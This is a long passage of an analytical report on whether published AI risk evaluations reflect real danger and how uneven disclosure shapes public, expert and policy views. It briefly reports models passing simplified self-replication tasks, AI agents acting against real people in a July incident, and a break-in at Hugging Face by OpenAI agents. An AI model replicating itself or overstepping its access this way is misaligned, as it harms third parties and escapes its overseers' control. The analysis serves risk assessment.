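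Protect Democracy's objection is mainly about those rules. Its lead lawyer on the case, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that when only a few powerful people know the criteria and the justifications, the result is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She added that secrecy leads to mistakes that more openness could prevent. An official could hold back one company's model and approve a rival's equally dangerous one, and outsiders would have no standard to cite if they objected.

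The secrecy seems to cover every domain alike, so it has less to do with the skew. If the government clears a model without explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the model did well in biology or whether anyone tested it. People may then rely even more on what developers and AISI choose to publish, which differs between domains.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the Act. The code names four risks for them to assess: cyber attack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and a combined category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The EU therefore gives persuasion its own category, as it does cyber attack, but again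 groups chemistry with biology.

Developers that sign the code send reports on their models to the AI Office. Under the Act, officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and they don't have to publish test scores. The Office could come to know more than AISI about how persuasive the latest models are, while the public still relies on experiments from 2025.

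## How well published scores track real danger

To show that readers rank the domains wrongly, we need a correct ranking for comparison. AI-assisted catastrophes are too rare to provide one, and the scores that developers and institutes publish can substitute only if higher scores reliably go with more harm. Biology is the best domain in which to check this, because researchers have measured both what novices can write with a model's help and what they can do in a laboratory.

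### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

In one of AISI's experiments, non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the group with models would have.

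In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory work themselves. The participants were recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates, and had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety and AI training, and had to work out which methods and materials to use. Three core tasks together served as a proxy for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

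Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

If models had raised the odds of doing the work as much as AISI found they raised the odds of writing a protocol, about 19 of the 77 would have finished, 3.8 times the internet group's success rate. The trial's 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so an effect that large is unlikely. But the low end of AISI's interval would imply a ratio of about 2.5, just inside the trial's range. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, even before accounting for the difference between the tasks.

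The trial was also too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and outside experts had predicted a clear benefit too. Because so few participants completed the tasks, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

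The partial results suggest that the models may have helped modestly. People with models did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with models succeeded at a typical task 1.4 times as often as the internet group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

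*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites another experiment that points to the same gap between knowledge and practice. On biology tasks done at a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

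### Clumsy hands or bad advice

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on skills people learn only by practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. If so, better models would change little. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on this barrier, since some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

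The trial's records suggest that the models were partly to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks. The task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished the task.

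The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They also cope better with badly written questions. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much more. The 29 may have been the more able participants, and a novice can still ruin an experiment after getting perfect advice. SecureBio carried out the reanalysis with RAND and also helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some stake in showing that a model's knowledge matters.

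The trial's models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. AISI says that novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but it gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for growing cells. A link between use and success could also arise because keen participants both use the model more and work harder at the task.

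Published question scores and written plans therefore probably overstated how much mid-2025 models could help a novice in a laboratory. The trial probably understates what late-2026 models can do. Neither kind of evidence is much use for judging how much models help trained scientists, who are better at spotting a model's errors.

### Why so much of the evidence is benchmarks

Much of the evidence developers have published comes from benchmarks, which are the hardest kind to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biology tests in developers' latest reports as of June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares are probably out of date, since the November 2026 cards relied more on expert trials.

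Ho and Berg think that a low benchmark score is good evidence of low risk, while a high one is ambiguous. A model that can't answer questions about virology is unlikely to guide someone through the work, but a model that can answer them might still be a poor guide. Finding errors planted in a published protocol, an example from Batalis (2026) in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, is a different ability from working out why a user's experiment has failed. Benchmarks were therefore most useful when models were weak, and became harder to interpret as the possible danger grew.

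Tests other than benchmarks were often even harder to interpret. For one trial, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the performance of people using only the internet, who had scored 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this would seem to require a score of 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic didn't report its range. Publishing the range wouldn't help an attacker, so safety concerns can't explain omissions like this one. Even so, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out that the model would give attackers serious help.

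Laboratory trials are rare mainly because they are slow. An organizer of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), put its cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two leading biology benchmarks. But the trial took four people more than a year, while companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The organizer proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks used in the meantime are still meaningful.

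Quick trials can give false reassurance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial that compared how well the company's model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nobody did laboratory work, one participant was a large outlier, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". A comparison between two models can't show that by itself, because both might help a great deal. A small sample also makes it easy to miss a real effect.

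Another problem is who decides which results are published. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a large laboratory study funded by the Forum and the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Its funders and design match those of Hong and colleagues' trial, so it is evidently the same study and not a second result. The Forum also said that independent experts in biosafety and national security would review the findings, and that this review would determine whether and when they were published. Hong and colleagues report that their advisory board, which included a representative of each of these two funders, authorized publication.

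Such a board would find it much easier to approve publication of a small effect than a large one. If other trials go through similar reviews, the published ones could look more reassuring than the full set, even if every researcher is honest. AISI did publish its alarming result on protocols, which is evidence against the idea that such reviews strongly filter results, at least in government.

### What flaw counts and test ranges measure

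Cyber tests look closer to real attacks because many of them use real software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought this model so dangerous that it gave selected organizations early access through Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. An attacker needs to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI assessed these two skills separately.

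The evidence is clearer for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview and at benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

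The best evidence of Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was the number of high-severity and critical flaws across 21 notable organizations, which was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in writing exploits but a much less certain one in finding flaws.

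Even a perfect count of flaws would be an ambiguous measure of danger, because finding a flaw makes software safer if a defender patches it but adds to the danger if an attacker gets to it first. The count could therefore rise while danger falls. The speed of repair matters more, so it is more worrying that only one in eight of Anthropic's reported flaws has a known patch than that the total is high.

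Success on a test range with no active defenders may overstate what a model could do to a company that is watching its network. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI concluded that the model could exploit systems with weak security, but it left ranges with active monitoring and live incident response for later work. Zero Energy also had no security staff.

Ranges and benchmarks can also understate a model's ability. AISI raised one model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points by improving only its instructions and the tools it could use, which a patient attacker could also do. In AISI's accident in July, agents acted against real people and organizations, which is evidence that these abilities work outside a simulation.

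Skeptics have also argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that its release caused no catastrophe. That is some evidence that high scores don't lead directly to catastrophe. It is weaker evidence that the ability is harmless, because safeguards, patches or a lack of interested attackers could also explain why nothing happened. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. But it calls evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact, and a doubling in task length doesn't necessarily mean twice as many successful attacks.

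Overall, published cyber evidence probably overstates the immediate danger to well-monitored organizations. For neglected systems it may be about right or too low.

### Chemistry, persuasion and autonomy

No trial like the one in biology has checked chemistry scores against what people can do in practice, though Active Site says it could test chemical synthesis in the same way. If the pattern in biology holds for chemistry, good answers to chemistry questions overstate what a novice could make with a model's help. Reporting chemistry and biology results together could instead understate the danger by hiding a real improvement in chemistry.

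A persuasion test can measure the effect itself. When AISI's volunteers changed their minds after talking to a model, that was a small instance of what people worry about. The score probably still overstates the effect of a single conversation outside the test, because the volunteers were paid and attentive, and it doesn't measure how many people a campaign would reach.

Average scores on autonomy tests can overstate danger, because a model copying itself would need to get through several stages in a row without anyone noticing. AISI reported that by the summer of 2025 two models had passed more than 60% of a set of simplified self-replication tasks, but it thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The core tasks in the biology trial were hard to finish for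 the same reason. Models also did best at the early stages of self-replication and struggled with the later ones, a difference that an average score can hide.

For automated research, METR has started to measure directly how much AI helps. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a METR pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training code run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is close to METR's estimate of 1.9 for the pace of progress at Anthropic, but the two figures measure different things. The pilot may overstate how much faster a whole research program would go, because it used a single, well-defined task and much of a researcher's work is harder to define. It could also understate the total contribution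 of AI, because it compared one model with another, and even the slower group had a capable model.

### No common unit

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on a virology test, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, and Anthropic's Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to replace the company's researchers. These percentages can't be ranked against one another because each is a share of a different set of tasks, and the people who built each test could have made it easier or harder.

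Experiments with people are also hard to compare, because they measure different outcomes. Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory tasks, and METR measured hours. In the trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. A twofold improvement in one study would have quite different consequences from the same improvement in another.

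OpenAI sets the threshold for each verdict separately in each domain, based on what a model can do in that domain. Because it uses the same words in every domain, the verdicts look more comparable than they are. Critical is worse than High within cyber, but a model rated Critical in cyber will not necessarily cause more deaths than one rated High in biology.

A model with a lower risk rating can add more expected deaths than one with a higher rating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model rated High in biology raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. That adds 100 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that a model rated Critical in cyber leads to ten more attacks on hospitals each year, with two deaths in each, which adds 20. If the biological attack were ten times less likely both with and without the model, the biology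 model could have the same test scores but would add only 10 expected deaths a year, fewer than the cyber model.

To rank the domains, someone would have to estimate how many people want to attack, how much a model improves their chances, and how much damage a successful attack would do. They would also have to decide how to weigh deaths against stolen money or a manipulated election. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* attempted one of these steps by associating a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the biology trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That link is a judgment, and each of the other domains would need a similar one.

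Safeguards complicate the ranking further, because most attackers will face them. AISI found safeguards much easier to bypass for harmful requests outside biology, so a model that is equally capable in two domains could still be more dangerous in one of them. This difference mostly disappears with downloadable models, because users can easily remove the safeguards.

Researchers can show different published results to different groups of people and see whether the groups then rank the domains differently. Without a true ranking to compare against, they couldn't tell which group was closer to the truth.

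## Surveys and experiments on how people judge risk from what they see

Government death counts show which causes kill the most people. In the 1970s, psychologists in Oregon used these counts to measure how well Americans judged danger, and compared people's mistakes with newspaper coverage. Their studies are still the usual evidence that publicity distorts views of risk.

### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge the frequency of 41 causes of death, from smallpox to heart disease. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, were shown pairs of causes and asked which killed more Americans each year, and how many times more. Students chose correctly 71% of the time and League members 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their choices were unreliable unless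 one cause killed more than twice as many people as the other.

In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. As a starting point, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution caused 1,000. The table shows the first group's average estimates for seven causes, and the number of deaths from each that the local newspaper reported on 184 days in 1975.

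| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Deaths in the newspaper |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers.

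People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so they saw much smaller differences than existed. Stroke killed 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but students estimated the ratio at about 106. If people judge AI risks the same way, they will think the risks in the five domains are more similar than they are, and reporting on the domains more evenly won't correct that.

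The mistakes about particular causes of death were closer to a consistent bias. Most of the overrated causes were sensational, such as tornadoes, floods and murder, while most of the underrated ones were undramatic diseases. The estimate for homicide was too low, but it was still about twice what the general pattern predicted for a cause that common. The estimate for diabetes was only about a third of what the pattern predicted.

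Combs and Slovic (1979) counted reports of deaths in two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarizes the results. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The correlation between people's estimates of deaths from each cause and the number of deaths reported was about 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. After the researchers allowed for how common each cause was, the correlation was 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

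News coverage of deaths is still lopsided. In more recent figures from the University of Pennsylvania, heart disease got one news article for every 323 Americans it killed, while terrorism got 36 articles for every death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* fairly points out that nobody should expect coverage to match the death toll exactly. The mismatch can mislead readers only if they treat the news as a sample of what kills people.

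### Whether coverage causes the mistakes

The correlation of 0.89 between newspaper coverage and people's estimates could arise because newspapers mislead their readers, because editors print more about the dangers readers already fear, or both. Slovic and colleagues point out that journalism research has found influence in both directions. Dramatic deaths may also be more newsworthy and easier to remember, in which case coverage and estimates would be correlated even if nobody read the paper.

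The Oregon group favored an explanation based on the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People using it judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples. This usually works, since common events are easier to recall, but a recent disaster or a vivid film also makes an event easier to recall or imagine. Sales of earthquake insurance, for instance, jump after a quake and then fall steadily as memories fade. A detailed account of a cyber attack could therefore make cyber attacks seem more dangerous even to a reader who already knew they were possible.

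Availability is about one person's memory. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues described a wider process, the social amplification of risk. Journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on news of a hazard, and each can make it seem larger or smaller. The public reaction then has its own effects, such as new laws or lost sales, which make further news. Something like this happened in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Scientists raised some remote risks themselves and were at first praised for it. Then speculation grew, and the scientists came to be seen as villains. According to one account that Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". A developer that puts one alarming verdict at the front of its system card could set off a similar process for that risk domain without changing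 how people see the others.

These ideas are plausible, but the finding that made them famous has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for replications of the 1978 work and found two, one German and one Swiss, that had collected both people's estimates and measures of media coverage. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated them relative to quiet ones only in the original American data. The three datasets combined fitted a model without this bias about seven times better than a model with it.

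The number of deaths people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates in every country. Pachur suggests that people consider where a memory comes from and discount what they have seen only in the media.

This is a problem for the hypothesis that uneven publication misleads the public. But the two later studies were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and asked only about numbers of deaths. Pachur allows that the media may still affect how worried people feel. The bigger difference is that most people have no personal experience of harm from AI to draw on. Someone who reads too much about murder may still know several people with diabetes, but nobody knows a victim of a pandemic that an AI model helped to start. Many people do know a victim of hacking or online fraud, which could make cyber risk seem the most pressing even if system cards had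 no influence.

### What people do with a missing branch

Slovic and colleagues also describe an experiment whose setup resembles a system card that omits a domain. Students looked at a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how many failures out of 100 each reason caused. One group saw six main causes and a line for "all other problems". Other groups saw only three of those causes and the same line.

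The students with the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "other" and another 39% to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. One of the shorter diagrams left out those three causes, so students who saw it should have put about 47% under "other". They put only about twice 7.8% there, and spread most of the missing failures over the causes they could see. In a second study, people with a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start.

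Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly, so expertise in a subject evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will notice what a document leaves out. Mechanics, however, have less reason to suspect a diagram of omitting something than AI specialists have to suspect a company of it. In Jin, Luca and Martin's laboratory game, receivers trusted silence too much even though they knew that another player had chosen what to show them.

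The instructions had warned everyone that the listed causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. A vague warning like this may be close to useless, and Lichtenstein and colleagues got the same result when they tried to correct the mistakes about causes of death. They told 30 students that publicity and vividness mislead people and asked them not to let this affect their answers. These students did no better than 22 who got no warning. In a second attempt, students saw earlier answers that were badly wrong and tried to improve on them. When the likely causes of error were explained to them, 53.8% of their new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52.4% without the explanation.

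Neither warning specified which answers to raise or by how much. A notice in a system card could be more useful if it said that the company had withheld alarming results in biology, because readers would then know to raise their estimates of biological risk.

### Headlines about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether attention to one kind of AI risk draws attention away from another. Critics of the AI industry have often argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from existing harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If so, heavy reporting on AI's cyber risks could lower concern about its biological risks even when the biological risks have not changed.

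The researchers ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. A control group read nothing. The other groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

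Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second study, ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. In the third and largest study, they rose by 0.11, which was not significant.

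Uneven reporting can still skew people's views without distracting them from other risks. If reports on cyber risks make people more worried about those risks without changing their views of biological ones, cyber still moves up the ranking. Even this effect may be modest, because alarming news about one danger from AI seems to make people somewhat more worried about AI in general. In the first study, the same headlines about existential risk also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18, so the gap between the two kinds of risk changed by only about 0.10. In the third study, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, and the second was not significant after adjustment.

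The participants read only five headlines and gave their ratings straight afterwards. Months of news about one domain could have a larger effect, or people could get used to it. The headlines also differed in subject, whereas system cards differ mainly in how much they report about each subject. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people respond to what they read about AI risk, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to gaps in reporting.

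### What the public worries about

The same experiments roughly show how the public ranks AI risks. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Their main concerns were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. This was true even of people who had just read five headlines about catastrophe.

That ranking has little to do with what developers publish about dangerous abilities. Job losses and bias are outside all five risk domains. Misinformation is closest to persuasion, which takes up very little of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. If people ranked dangers by the amount of published test evidence, misinformation should have come near the bottom. This counts against the hypothesis, at least for the public. The result should be read with some caution because participants answered in the first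 half of 2024, before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks and about two years before the cyber reports of autumn 2026.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found that people respond more to harms close to home. They tested messages on 1,063 people to learn which ones would get the public involved in AI governance. They argue that messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health raise concern. They consider extinction a poor subject for a campaign because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect extinction to their own lives.

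Both sets of results fit Pachur's finding that people trust their own circles more than the media, since almost everyone has seen a misleading post or knows someone worried about a job. Publication could still affect how people rank less familiar dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control. The categories in these studies are too broad to show that ranking, because "existential risk" can include an engineered pandemic, a cyber attack on a power grid and an AI system that escapes human control. A cleaner test would ask the same people to rank all five domains and say where they had heard about each, then ask them again after a major system card came out.

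### Experts' estimates of biological risk

Experts are more likely than the public to read the results of risk tests, and some of them have estimated how much those results matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. Both groups estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI models could do.

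The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts therefore associated a single published score with a fivefold increase in risk. The generalists gave similar answers.

Most participants didn't expect a model to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The result was published after the experts answered, so they hadn't overlooked it. But if an expert kept the old risk estimate because he hadn't heard about the result, that estimate would be too low by a factor of five, by the group's own reasoning.

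After August 2025, when the o3 result had been out for months, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts in connection with the laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new definition also counted outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion in damage.

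The second group's median showed little effect from the published o3 score, which was supposed to be very alarming. If the group had reacted as the first group expected to, its median should have been closer to 1.5%. The comparison is loose, because some participants may have been new to the subject and the groups had a different mix of specialists. Some participants may not have known about the score, while others may have thought that safeguards made up for it. People may also overestimate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds.

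The effect of the trial is clearer because the institute questioned the same people before and after it. Beforehand, their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI models would finish the core laboratory tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. Virologists expected 40% and 30%. Only about 5% of novices with models and 7% of those with only the internet finished, so the virologists had overestimated novices' general ability even more than the help the models would give. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

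That change is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second round, after forecasters had seen both the results and one another's forecasts.

Forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices with models succeeded, while the internet group stayed at 5%. Their median estimate was 0.7%, rising to 1.3% if half of the novices with models succeeded. One group of experts raised its estimate fivefold for a high score on a written test, while another only about doubled its estimate for a fivefold improvement in laboratory work. This is odd, because laboratory work is more direct evidence than a written test.

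These answers give a rough estimate of how much selective publication affects experts. A reassuring trial lowered the median forecast to 0.2%, and an alarming one might have raised it to 0.7%. Forecasters who saw only reassuring trials would underestimate the risk unless they allowed for the missing ones. To tell whether their ranking of the two domains was skewed, researchers would also need the same forecasters' answers to similar questions about cyber. They could have collected these by surveying the forecasters before and after AISI's Zero Energy result came out.

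### An experiment on uneven disclosure

An experiment could test the effect of gaps directly by using an invented model, whose risks would have a known true ranking, unlike those of real AI. The experimenters would decide how dangerous the model was, for example by grading the help it could offer an attacker as 8 out of 10 in both cyber and biology, and lower in the other domains. They would then write two short versions of its system card. The balanced version would report a named test, a score and a human baseline in every domain. The unbalanced version would keep all of this for cyber, but for biology it would include only a statement that the company had tested for it.

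Each participant would get one version at random. Half of each group would also see a notice that the company had withheld some biology results because they could help attackers. For the balanced card, the notice would refer to results beyond those in the card. The experiment needs a group that sees both the balanced card and the notice because the mention of secret results might alarm people even when they have plenty of other evidence.

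Everyone would then grade the model from 0 to 10 in each domain and earn a bonus for accuracy. The questions should be about what the model can do rather than expected deaths, because participants' views on how bad a pandemic would be could otherwise hide the effect of the card.

The main measure would be each person's grade for cyber minus the grade for biology, which should be zero. With invented results, the calculation might look like this:

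| Card | Average gap without notice | Average gap with notice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Balanced | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Unbalanced | 1.7 | 0.6 |

The missing biology results would have added 1.5 points to the gap without a notice and 0.6 with one, so the notice would have removed more than half of the skew. A negative gap among readers of the unbalanced card would mean that they found the omission alarming and overcorrected. The same gap for both cards would count against the hypothesis.

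If the gap varied between individuals with a standard deviation of 3 points, the experiment would need about 565 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a skew of half a point. Showing that a notice removed such a skew would take about 1,130 per group, or roughly 4,500 in all, because that comparison involves four averages and each adds some error. That total is slightly smaller than the sample in Hoes and Gilardi's third study.

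The wording of the notice is worth testing separately. The failed warnings of the 1970s suggest that "some results are withheld" will have little effect. A more specific notice could say that the company publishes most of its reassuring biology results and withholds most of its alarming ones. In the earlier example with two equally dangerous domains, a reader needed this information to move from a probability of 0.5 to 0.875.

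Few people will read a system card, so some participants should get a short news story about it instead. A reporter limited to 300 words might include the cyber score but leave out the notice. The experimenters should also question all participants again a week later, since the effect of GPT-4o's persuasive speech had almost vanished after that long.

Experts are too scarce to fill four large groups, so each expert could instead grade eight invented models, some with balanced cards and some without. Experimenters could then compare the same person's grades under both conditions. Because the models are invented, no one can rely on private knowledge about them. This makes the test fair but leaves out one way real experts might correct a skew. The experimenters could partly make up for this by asking each expert what share of alarming results they think real developers withhold in each domain.

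## Which disclosures moved policy in 2025 and 2026

If publication shapes policy, governments should act most often in the domains where developers have published the most alarming results. In 2026, nearly all of the US government's main actions on AI risk concerned hacking, by people using models or by the models themselves. The table lists these actions and the event that preceded each. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and code.

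| Date in 2026 | Official action | Preceding event | Link to that event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on testing models for cyber ability | Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview | No mention of it in the order; outside analysts make the link |
| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unpublished Amazon report | Officials described it to reporters the following week |
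| June 26 | Request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's private preview for officials | OpenAI disclosed the request |
| Late July | Two House bills on advanced models | Break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | Lawmakers cited it |
| September 30 | Senate subcommittee hearing | The same break-in | Witnesses described it in detail |

### The Mythos announcement

*Project Glasswing*, published by Anthropic on April 7, 2026, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Software makers had already patched the examples that Anthropic described, so other people could check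 them. Anthropic didn't plan to release the model to the public, but it gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

The news spread quickly. AISI published its evaluation of the model six days later, and security experts cited it widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

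The Trump administration at first mostly opposed rules for AI developers. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's order that developers test their models for safety and share the results with the government. By May 2026, the White House was considering its own review process. Platformer, in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, attributed the change to the AI model Mythos, and The Week, in *AI*, put Mythos first among three causes.

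In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) quotes an acquaintance from the national security world: "No one cared about AI until Mythos." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, also traces the June order to Mythos. The two organizations disagree about a lot, so their agreement here is some evidence that Mythos led to the order, although both are inferring the government's motives from outside.

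Even so, the order almost wasn't signed. On April 30 the administration had blocked an expansion of Anthropic's early-access program, Project Glasswing, according to the law firm Jones Walker. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts how the White House then invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Trump said he didn't want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

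Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly still wanted Trump to sign the order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to go further and make testing mandatory. Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony.

### A threshold for cyber only

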